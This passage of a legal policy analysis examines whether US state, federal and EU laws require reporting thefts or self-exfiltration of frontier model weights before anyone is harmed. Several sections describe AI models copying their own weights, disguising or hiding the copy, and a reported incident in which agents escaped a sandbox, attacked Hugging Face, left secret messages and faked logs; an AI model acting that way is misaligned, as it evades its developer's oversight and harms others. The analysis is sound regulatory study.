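That argument fails when a person steals the file, because the definition requires an incident that involves a model "doing" something, and the model has done nothing. The amount of the loss could also be disputed. The developer still has its own copy, so it has lost only the exclusive use of the weights. California and New York exclude any fall in the value of equity, so a drop in the share price would not count. A start-up whose only valuable asset is one model would have to separate the loss of secrecy from the fall in the company's value, though the two would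 be nearly the same loss.

The thief's later use of the copy can make the incident reportable. If the model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people, the incident is reportable both as catastrophic harm and as access that resulted in death. If the thief releases the copy to attack banks on its own, and it destroys $1.5 billion of property in a single incident, the developer has to report that even though nobody was hurt.

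Whether an attack counts as catastrophic depends partly on how closely the thief supervises the model. If skilled hackers carried out the $1.5 billion attack, choosing each target and approving each step, the model would be acting under human oversight. The incident then wouldn't count as catastrophic, and without an injury it wouldn't meet the weights clause either. The July 2025 text would have covered it, because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September version left out assistance. This made sense for ordinary customers, who could do similar damage with other software, but it also excluded one of the most likely uses of stolen weights.

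The single-incident requirement narrows the definition further. The July text had also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which the trade groups criticized as too broad. Under the enacted wording, a gang that used a stolen copy to commit forty separate $50 million frauds would cause $2 billion in losses without reaching the threshold.

### When a model takes its own weights

Self-exfiltration differs from ordinary theft because the model itself acts. A model that copies itself to an outside server without permission is evading its developer's control, and the same act by a person might well be theft. Such copying lacks only one element of the definition of catastrophic risk, a disaster of the required size.

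If the copy does no damage, the developer would have to count the escape itself as a loss of more than $1 billion in property. This argument is stronger than it was for a human thief, because the model has acted, but the loss is still hard to value. If the copy sits on a rented server that nobody else ever opens, the developer may have lost very little. The clause on loss of control doesn't help, because it has its own injury condition.

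The clause on deception is more likely to apply because it does not require harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It would probably cover a model that disguised the copying as a routine backup or deleted the record of it, because the ability to escape and hide the escape bears directly on the risk that a model will evade control.

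An AI agent assigned to cut storage costs might move the weights to a cheaper outside provider, against company rules, and record the move accurately in the log. The transfer was unauthorized, but the agent didn't hide it, so the developer doesn't have to report it under any of the four clauses until someone is injured.

The deception clause could apply to some thefts by people. An insider might instruct the developer's model to falsify the access logs while the insider copies the weights. The clause doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative, so the falsified logs could count as the model deceiving the developer. The incident would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that it showed only that an employee was dishonest. The same theft would not be reportable if the insider falsified the logs without the model's help.

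### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's definition had its first public test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a theft of OpenAI's weights, and the published accounts do not describe any copy of them leaving the company.

Hugging Face also stores customers' private models, so the break-in might have exposed their weights. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, reported that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data, but did not say whether they had reached private models. Even if they had accessed the weights of a private frontier model, the weights clause would have required a report only if that access led to an injury.

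The incident also did not cause harm on a catastrophic scale. The models' conduct closely fits the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without direction and evaded their developer's control. But there were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage approaching $1 billion. The clause on loss of control does not apply for the same reason.

Whether the deception clause applied is harder to decide. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a report by the AI research nonprofit METR found that the agents (copies of the models working in parallel) had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. Faking the logs looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

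California's exemption covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. An evaluator who asks a model to break into a practice system has not asked it to falsify its logs. KQED's claim that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad. OpenAI could still argue that the falsified logs did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but that argument is weak because the models had just attacked a real company.

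### California's response

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local doesn't quote him on which of the four clauses he considered. A spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

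The agency was right about the injury condition, but it answered before two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. If those findings about the logs are correct, the agency has reason to reconsider the deception clause. The spokesperson's point is also less persuasive for stolen weights. Requiring AI companies to report every phishing email would overwhelm the office, but thefts of frontier weights should be far rarer, and each one matters more.

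Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a lack of reports could mean that there were no incidents, that the incidents hurt nobody, or that companies ignored the law.

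Wiener mainly criticized Governor Gavin Newsom. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that the broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Only he can sue for penalties under SB 53, so his reading of the deception clause matters most in practice. He may find it hard to learn what OpenAI knew. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May but limited the outside researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the failures.

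On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

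Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the added costs would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that young companies often can't absorb such costs.

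The proposal would do little about stolen weights. OpenAI's definition covers a model that breaks into another company, as OpenAI's own models did, but not a person who breaks into OpenAI and takes a model. Stronger cybersecurity might prevent some thefts, but the injury condition would still apply to those that succeeded.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and that it was unclear whether any changes could pass in time. The Department of Technology's annual review is not an obvious way to remove the condition later, because "critical safety incident" is not among the definitions it must consider. Cal OES can adopt regulations that recognize equivalent federal reporting rules, but the law does not expressly allow it to rewrite the definition.

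New York's and Illinois's laws provide for a wider review, requiring their agencies to publish annual reports that include any recommended changes to the law, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. In these reports, the agencies will also summarize the critical safety incidents they have reviewed. Thefts that have not yet hurt anyone will mostly be missing from those summaries unless developers report them voluntarily, so the agencies may have little evidence of how often the injury condition exempts a theft from reporting.

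## Rules that would count a theft before anyone is hurt

Legislators have drafted two alternatives to the injury condition. A risk test requires a report if access to the weights shows an increased risk of severe harm. An access test requires one whenever someone reads, changes or takes the weights without permission, even if no harm seems likely. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a risk test, but neither version took effect. The access test is in a bill, the FRONTIER Act.

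### The risk test in California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a year before he introduced SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to California's attorney general. The bill defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, so the harm itself did not have to occur. One of the four was the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

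The bill's backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Public debate was mostly about developers' liability for harm and the bill's possible effect on open-weight models, and the reporting clause got little attention. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size and ignored how people used them, so his veto isn't much evidence against the risk test.

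New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used the same list of six things that can happen to weights. An incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's injury condition.

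SB 1047 required the incident itself to increase the risk, while the New York text required only that the incident provide evidence of an increased risk, which could have existed for some time. If a brief intrusion revealed that the weights had been on an unprotected server for a year, the developer would probably have had to report the intrusion under the New York text even if the intruder took nothing.

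Neither text specified how large the increase had to be. "Demonstrable" describes the quality of the evidence, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million would have counted if someone could demonstrate it. Nobody can measure such risks that finely, so in practice developers would have used their own judgment.

### The access test in Congress

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the state laws' wording on weights but omits the injury condition. Of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, only harm from a catastrophic risk requires that someone be harmed. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told Ripon Advance that it requires "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", but the weights clause doesn't require the access to be serious.

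The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, so the access test would replace the injury condition in California, New York and Illinois. The bill doesn't specify what happens to the override if a court strikes down the federal duties, so developers could end up with no duty to report under state or federal law. Some early critics who liked the bill's aims objected to this gap and also wanted the whistleblower protections from the Great American AI Act draft.

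OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supports federal reporting of serious AI incidents but is still "working to define which incidents should be covered" (Lehane, 2026). He also expected OpenAI to support federal legislation that materially raises the safety bar.

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. The bill's record showed no further action by early September.

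The executive branch has moved faster but has not issued a binding rule. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA then published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

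A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would probably meet that definition of a control incident, so the agencies no longer require outside harm before self-exfiltration counts. The definition doesn't cover theft by people, because the guidance treats an attack on a computer system or its information as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

### Three events under the three tests

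The tests give different results for a foreign intelligence service that copies a developer's newest model, a contractor who opens a folder of weights by mistake, and a thief who copies a model the developer retired two years ago. In each case, the model is above the compute threshold and nobody has been hurt yet.

| Event | Injury condition | Risk test | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state copies the newest model | No report unless an injury follows | Report, almost certainly | Report |
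| A contractor opens a weights folder by mistake | No report | Usually no report | Report, probably |
| A thief copies an outdated model | No report unless an injury follows | Doubtful | Report |

The developer could still dispute the first case under a risk test. It might argue that the foreign state wants to study the model or build a commercial rival, and that neither makes mass casualties more likely. It might also cite its own published assessment that the model poses little risk. But such assessments often depend on the developer screening requests and the model refusing dangerous ones. Neither safeguard protects a stolen copy, so the developer would have to assess what the model can do without them. If the model can give real help with a biological weapon, the theft increases the risk even if the state has no plans to build one, because someone else may steal the state's copy.

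The contractor's ability to read the files counts as access, even if the contractor closed the folder after ten seconds. If an administrator had set the permissions wrongly, the developer seems to have a weak argument that the access was authorized because its own system let the contractor in, since nobody entitled to grant access had meant to grant it.

Under a risk test, the contractor's visit would not normally be reportable if intact logs showed that no data had left the folder. New York's first version might still have required a report if the same wrong setting had exposed the weights to hundreds of other accounts, because the visit would then be evidence of a larger danger, even though it had not increased that danger.

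The outdated model is the hardest case for a risk test. If anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as capable, the thief has gained little that could hurt people. The old model could still do harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A thief could presumably build a similar worm with the stolen model, but could also have built it with a public one, so the theft would add little to the risk.

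Under the access test, the model's age doesn't matter. The bill goes by the number of operations used in training, which doesn't fall as better models appear. A report about a retired model can still be useful, because developers may store old and new weights in the same system. A thief who reached the retired model may have found a route to the current one, and the government could warn other companies that use the same storage software.

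### The argument for reporting access alone

The argument for the access test is that copying can't be undone, the developer can't observe what a thief does with the copy, and governments can help only if they act early. If all three are true, a report required only after an injury would come too late for governments to help.

The first premise is mostly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Stolen weights are a little different because at first there may be only one stolen copy. Police who reach an engineer's apartment on the evening of the theft might seize the only drive, and a cloud company might freeze the thief's account before the thief downloads the file. Both actions require somebody to tell the authorities within hours or days, so these exceptions strengthen the case for an early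 report.

The second premise holds for a thief who keeps the copy private, as an intelligence service would. A thief who sells access is easier to catch, because developers can train a model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question and then ask that question of services they suspect of running a stolen copy. This works only if the thief lets strangers use the model and hasn't trained it to stop giving that answer.

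Governments can sometimes learn things about a stolen model that the developer can't, for instance by intercepting messages about it, and they are more likely to recognize a copy if the developer has already reported the theft. The developer's inability to track the copy is therefore a reason to report early, but only to an agency that can look for it or pass the report to one that can.

The third premise is too strong as stated. Late reports have some value, since prosecutors can charge a thief years afterward and other developers can still learn how the thief got in. Some defensive steps also stay useful for months. If a government knows that criminals have a model that is good at hacking, it can urge hospitals and banks to fix known weaknesses. If the model is good at biology, the government can ask companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. But these steps work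 better before an attack than after one, and the argument needs only this weaker premise.

An early reporting rule also needs someone who can act on the report, and existing laws are weak here. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a developer reports a theft promptly but its systems delete the access logs after 30 days, investigators may have nothing to examine by the time they ask. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review every developer's report but would give them no power to demand documents about a theft. A duty to preserve the logs would make an early report much more useful.

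With these corrections, the argument shows that the law should not require an injury before a theft must be reported. In the foreign intelligence service example, waiting for an injury could mean that the developer never tells the government about the theft, and the only benefit would be fewer reports.

This argument doesn't show that the access test is better than the risk test, though, because a risk test also lets the duty begin before anyone is hurt. The case for the access test also depends on the plausible premise that a developer can't reliably judge the risk soon after a theft. In the first few days, the company may not know who the intruder was, how much they copied, or whether they also took the decryption keys. It also has a reason to prefer the conclusion that the risk is low. If it wrongly reaches that conclusion under a risk test, it may not report the theft, and the government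 can't check a decision it never hears about. The access test requires the developer to decide only whether someone reached the weights without permission, and the government can then estimate the danger itself.

The choice between the two tests therefore depends on whether it is worse for governments to receive many reports of harmless incidents or to miss a few dangerous thefts. For frontier weights, missing the thefts seems much worse, as long as governments can handle the number of harmless reports.

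### Objections to the access test

Critics can reasonably object that a rule requiring reports before anyone is hurt would also bring in harmless accidents involving contractors, confused engineers and misconfigured accounts. If, for illustration, ten frontier developers each had one case of accidental access a week, the Commerce Department would receive about 520 reports a year, or roughly two each working day. No public count of such accidents exists. A few officials could handle that number, but they might get so used to harmless reports that they miss the one that matters.

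Developers could help sort the reports by stating at the top of the form whether any data left the company, whether they had identified the person, and whether the model was among their most capable. Even reports of harmless incidents have some use in bulk. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals only what failed once. For example, twenty accidental openings at five companies might point to the same fault in a widely used storage product.

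The access test also gives companies a reason to authorize too many people. A contractor commits unauthorized access only if the company hadn't allowed it, so a developer could have fewer incidents to report by letting every employee and contractor read the weights, which would weaken security. The bill's rules on safety frameworks wouldn't clearly prevent this, because they require large developers to secure nonpublic weights against unauthorized "modification or transfer" but don't mention access. An access test would work better alongside a rule limiting how many people are authorized.

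The objection about staff is stronger, at least for the bill as introduced. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review every report from a developer but need not review reports from the public. It appropriates no money for this work, and the registration fee that large developers would pay can cover only the cost of running the registry. Congress could fix this by letting the fee pay for incident review too. An underfunded office would also be a problem under the injury condition and the risk test, because mishandling a report of a real theft does the same damage whichever rule required the report.

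An intelligence service that wants a company's weights might try to steal the reports to learn how someone else got them. Early reports would be especially attractive because the company may not have fixed the weakness yet. Under the injury condition, the weakness may be months old by the time anyone describes it to the government. The bill limits access to people who need the information, and the only basic contents it requires are the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Commerce could require more by regulation, but it should probably let developers leave out the technical details until they have fixed the weakness. The bill already allows them to amend a report, so they could add the details then.

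The last objection is that the bill could heavily penalize harmless errors. Its penalties accrue daily, so if a security team dismisses the contractor's ten-second visit as trivial and an auditor finds it 100 days after the deadline, the maximum penalty is $100 million. The bill's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers only the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, not an honest decision that an event wasn't reportable.

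A court could impose far less than the maximum, and the penalty is only for failing to report the visit, so the developer can avoid it by sending in a short form. Even so, a possible $100 million penalty for not reporting a harmless visit is out of proportion, and it would push companies to report everything, which makes the first problem worse. Congress could limit penalties to developers that knew of the access and deliberately or recklessly failed to report it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing safe harbors, which protect companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly. A safe harbor wouldn't help a company that never reported because it thought the event too small, so the two changes would work best together.

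These objections are reasons to narrow the access test, but they don't justify keeping the injury condition, which excludes access by the foreign intelligence service as well as by the contractor.

### Ways to narrow the access test

One way is to limit the duty to more capable models. Lehane wants frontier safety duties to be "proportionate to capabilities and risks", and to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. Such a limit could exempt the outdated model while covering the newest one. It could also cover a small but dangerous model that the compute threshold misses.

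Capability is hard to measure. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and a model may do better with better tools or further training. A thief can take as long as they like to find these improvements. A safer rule would exempt a model only if its developer can point to an open-weight model that performs at least as well on specified tests, including tests of dangerous skills. The thief could then have downloaded something just as useful. Exempting the theft would still mean losing the warning about how the thief got in, so the developer should have to report it if current weights were on the same system.

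Lawmakers could also keep a compute threshold and update it as technology changes. SB 1047 would have directed California's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to the copy of the bill on Legiplex, a database of legislation. A compute threshold is easier to apply than a capability test, but training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Raising the threshold could also exempt an older model that is still better at biology than anything available for download.

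A limit based on the amount copied looks more objective, since network logs record how much data leaves a system. If the duty to report began at 10% of the file, developers would not have to report a connection that broke after a few seconds. But a thief could take 0.5% a night and finish in 200 nights, so the limit would have to apply to the total copied over time. A thief could also compress the weights before copying them. Rounding weights from two bytes each to half a byte shrinks the file to a quarter of its original size, so the thief could take a usable version of the whole model without reaching a 30% limit.

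The amount copied also doesn't indicate how serious tampering is, since an attacker can alter the weights without copying any of them. The amount is more useful for deciding which reports officials read first than for deciding which incidents must be reported.

Another proposal might count only outside intruders, or only foreign governments and criminals. That would exclude the contractor's case, but also the engineer who copies the weights before joining a competitor. Foreign intelligence services can also recruit employees. Developers often can't identify an intruder within days, and some never do, so a rule that applied only to foreign governments would let a developer stay silent until it had worked out who was behind the theft.

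An exception should depend more on what happened to the weights than on who accessed them. Developers could immediately report all exfiltration, all modification and all access by outsiders. They could report access by an employee or contractor in a periodic list if the person acted by mistake and complete logs show that nothing was copied or changed. American health-privacy law makes a similar exception for some good-faith mistakes by staff. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send Commerce a summary of certain risk assessments every three months, and they could send the list on the same schedule. Smaller frontier developers would not have to send the summary, but they could still send the list.

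The exception would depend on the developer's own account of its logs, which a dishonest insider might have edited. It should not apply if the person who gained access could change the logs or if part of the record is missing. Under that condition, the developer would report the contractor's mistake as one line in a quarterly list, but would still have to file separate reports for the thefts of the new and old models.

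Reversing the burden of proof could also improve a risk test. The law would presume that any exfiltration of weights increases the risk of severe harm, and a developer that disagreed would have to send the government its reasons. But sending those reasons would amount to reporting the incident, so for stolen weights the rule would be close to an access test.

### What California may do next

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed recent study of how California should apply SB 53. It describes the law as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, and it doesn't propose abandoning this general approach. It traces the approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025),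 which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

Singer and colleagues recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider how that information is sorted to be one of the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined Cal OES.

This recommendation fits either a risk test or a narrowed access test, since "serious" could describe the likely harm or the theft itself. It is harder to reconcile with the injury condition. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. For stolen weights, the injury condition delays that evidence until someone has been hurt, and lawmakers would want to see it before then.

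Newsom also ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed the tougher bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanding safety incident reporting and giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The summary of the plan doesn't specify which incidents to add. The reporting change matters more for stolen weights, because shutdown authority would be little use against a thief's copy.

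Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature deleted just the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the weights clause, California would have the same access test as the FRONTIER Act, including its problem with the contractor.

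## Weight theft as a serious incident under EU law

It is unclear whether EU law requires a developer to report a theft of model weights that hasn't yet harmed anyone outside the company. The AI Act, which is binding, requires providers to report "serious incidents", but it defines them by the harm that follows and doesn't mention weights. The Code of Practice, which is voluntary, sets a deadline for reporting exfiltration of weights even if no harm has followed.

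### The Act's definition

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers must report this information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

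Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

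These outcomes cover much more than the death or bodily injury in California's weights clause. If a gang used a stolen copy to empty 100,000 bank accounts, the European definition would probably cover it as serious harm to property, but California's clause would not. The word "indirectly" also makes causation easier to establish. The definition includes, for example, the harm to a patient who loses her leg because malware has shut down the nearest hospital. But some harm still has to occur. If the developer discovers the theft in March and the patient is injured in September, the Act, read literally, requires no report in March.

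The Act's history supports the literal reading. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered any incident that leads, "might have led or might lead" to one of the listed harms. A theft of weights easily fits "might lead", but the final text kept only "leads". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists model theft among the dangers that a provider's cybersecurity should address. The legislators had therefore considered theft, but they connected it to the duty to secure a model, not to the definition of a serious incident.

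The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 covers models. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, and stored weights have none. A strict reading would therefore exclude every theft from storage. But Article 55(1)(c) applies the definition to providers of models, so it makes more sense to include incidents that involve only a model.

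A theft might fall under the outcome on fundamental rights if the model contains personal data, but this argument has two problems. Models can memorize personal data from their training text, and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone steals such a model because the developer protected it badly, the developer may have breached its duty under privacy law to keep personal data secure. However, the definition requires the incident to lead to a breach of the law, and here the breach came before the theft and made it possible. The argument also wouldn't cover a theft from a developer that had protected the data properly.

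### The Code's wording

Measure 9.3 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The measure's other three entries repeat the outcomes in Article 3(49) almost word for word, but the cybersecurity entry has no counterpart in the Act. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum that a term covers, so every exfiltration of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, regardless of the model's value.

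The same glossary gives companies an argument against reporting. The Act's definition prevails where the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. A company could therefore argue that Measure 9.3, which is headed "Reporting timelines", only sets deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition. On this view, the entry on cybersecurity would still shorten a signatory's deadline for reporting a theft that led to a death from ten days to five. A theft that caused none of the harms in the Act's definition would have no deadline because it would not be a serious incident.

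Another difficulty is the measure's opening condition, which is met when "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach, or when a signatory reasonably suspects that the model helped cause it. This fits self-exfiltration, where the model's own actions cause the breach, and thefts in which someone tricks the developer's AI agent into opening the storage. It doesn't fit a theft in which a bribed engineer copies the file without the model's help, because the model is then what was stolen, not a cause of the theft.

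However, this wording probably doesn't exclude human thieves. The Code's definition of exfiltration expressly covers access by an unauthorized actor, and the brackets around "self-" would be pointless if only the model's own conduct counted. If the measure left out people who act without the model's help, it would miss most of the thefts developers are likely to face. Including them also fits the Code's purpose, because a spy with a copy of the weights can be at least as dangerous as a model that has copied itself.

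The conflict with the Act's definition is harder to resolve. The best argument for reporting is that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025), and presumably did not mean to endorse a five-day deadline for reports that companies could choose not to make. But their endorsement can't amend the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

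On balance, a company that signed the Code should report a theft of weights even if no further harm follows, because it promised to. The Act itself probably doesn't require the report unless the theft counts as harm to property. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code alone. However, the AI Office takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and if the company broke its promise to report, the Office would have less reason to accept its signature as evidence of compliance.

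The AI Office might also learn of a theft through an updated Model Report. Signatories send the office this report before releasing a model, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. Latham & Watkins point out that signatories should update the report if they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds. The explanation may depend on filters that screen users' requests, and a stolen copy runs without them. A signatory could therefore have to revise its report after a theft even if it didn't regard the theft as a serious incident.

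### Whether stolen weights are harmed property

Theft of weights alone is most likely to count as a serious incident under the Act if it is treated as serious harm to property, because that harm could occur at the moment of the theft. The Act does not define "property". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as part of the right to property, which supports counting weights as property. But the EU's directive on trade secrets says that it should not create exclusive rights in secret information, so a trade secret is less clearly property than a patent.

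The Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems uses the same definition of a serious incident. Its criteria for property harm include the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Weight theft would easily meet both criteria, because weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and the developer can't make them secret again once someone has copied them.

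It is less clear that copying the weights harms them, since the developer loses only its exclusive use of them. Tampering is a clearer case of harm, because an attacker who corrupts the weights and their backups has damaged property in the ordinary sense, even without taking anything.

Article 3(49) does not exclude harm to the provider's own property, but the reporting duty exists mainly to protect other people. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must similarly compensate consumers for damage that a defective product does to their other belongings, but not for damage to the product itself. If the same reasoning applies here, the theft of a developer's own weights isn't a serious incident. A theft would more plausibly count as one if the developer's model broke into another company and copied that company's private weights, because the model would then have harmed someone else's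 property.

Treating weight theft as serious harm to property would also make the reporting duty depend on a model's commercial value instead of its danger. The theft of a popular writing assistant might be reportable, while the theft of an unprofitable research model with strong biology skills might not. The Code allows 15 days to report harm to property, which is a long time when a theft is still in progress. The AI Office could reasonably argue that stolen weights are seriously harmed property, but a developer that disagreed would have a credible defense.

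### What a report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine kinds of information that signatories must record and report to the best of their knowledge. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two can follow later. The right-hand column below applies each kind to a case in which a thief copies the weights.

| Required information | What it could mean after a theft |
|---|---|
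| Start and end dates | When the copying began and stopped, with estimates allowed |
| Harm and victims | Perhaps only the developer's own loss so far |
| Chain of events | How the thief reached the storage |
| Model involved | Which version the thief took |
| Material on the model's involvement | Access and transfer logs |
| The company's response | Closing accounts, replacing keys, calling the police |
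| Recommendations to the authorities | Asking a cloud company to freeze the thief's account |
| Root cause analysis | Which defenses failed, and why |
| Connected patterns | Earlier attempts on the same storage |

The drafters seem to have been thinking more of harmful outputs than of theft. The root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, but there are none if someone copied the weights. The analysis must also cover any "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", which under the Code include security measures, so the company must still explain how the thief got past them.

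The version of the model matters more after a theft than the list suggests. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, including some with few or no safety measures. A thief who takes a version from before safety training doesn't need to remove any refusals. The list also omits facts an investigator would want early, such as how much of the file the thief copied and whether the thief has the decryption key. A careful company would include both in the chain of events.

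Signatories must note any required information they don't yet have. They must also prepare in advance to collect it, because evidence may be overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of an incident, as the Code's preamble explains. They must keep what they gather for at least five years. These rules partly close the gap that LaRoche found in American state laws, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a company from deleting a routine access log before anyone suspected a theft.

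The Code also requires signatories to look for serious incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. The three American state laws have no equivalent. After a theft, these measures could help a developer connect its stolen model with a later attack. The duty to search is most useful if theft alone is not a serious incident under the Act, because the developer would then have to report only once it learned of some harm.

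The Code's rule on near misses also depends on whether theft alone is a serious incident. If it is, an intruder caught just before opening the storage is a near miss. If it isn't, the theft itself looks like a near miss, and the company would mention it only as part of a pattern connected to another incident. But the Code's definition of a near miss requires that the serious incident "ultimately did not" happen, and nobody can know that about a stolen file that someone may use years later. The patterns also come from post-market monitoring, which runs from when a model goes on the market until the provider retires it, so they need not include attempts on a model still in training.

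### The template and the missing guidance

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent, as summarized in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). It also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to delay while their lawyers discuss fault.

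The template gives some support for reading the Code and the Act together, since a company fills in the Code's fields to meet the Act's duty. But the template only covers how to describe an incident, and doesn't set criteria for which incidents a company must report. Latham & Watkins had complained two months earlier that the Code left those criteria unspecified.

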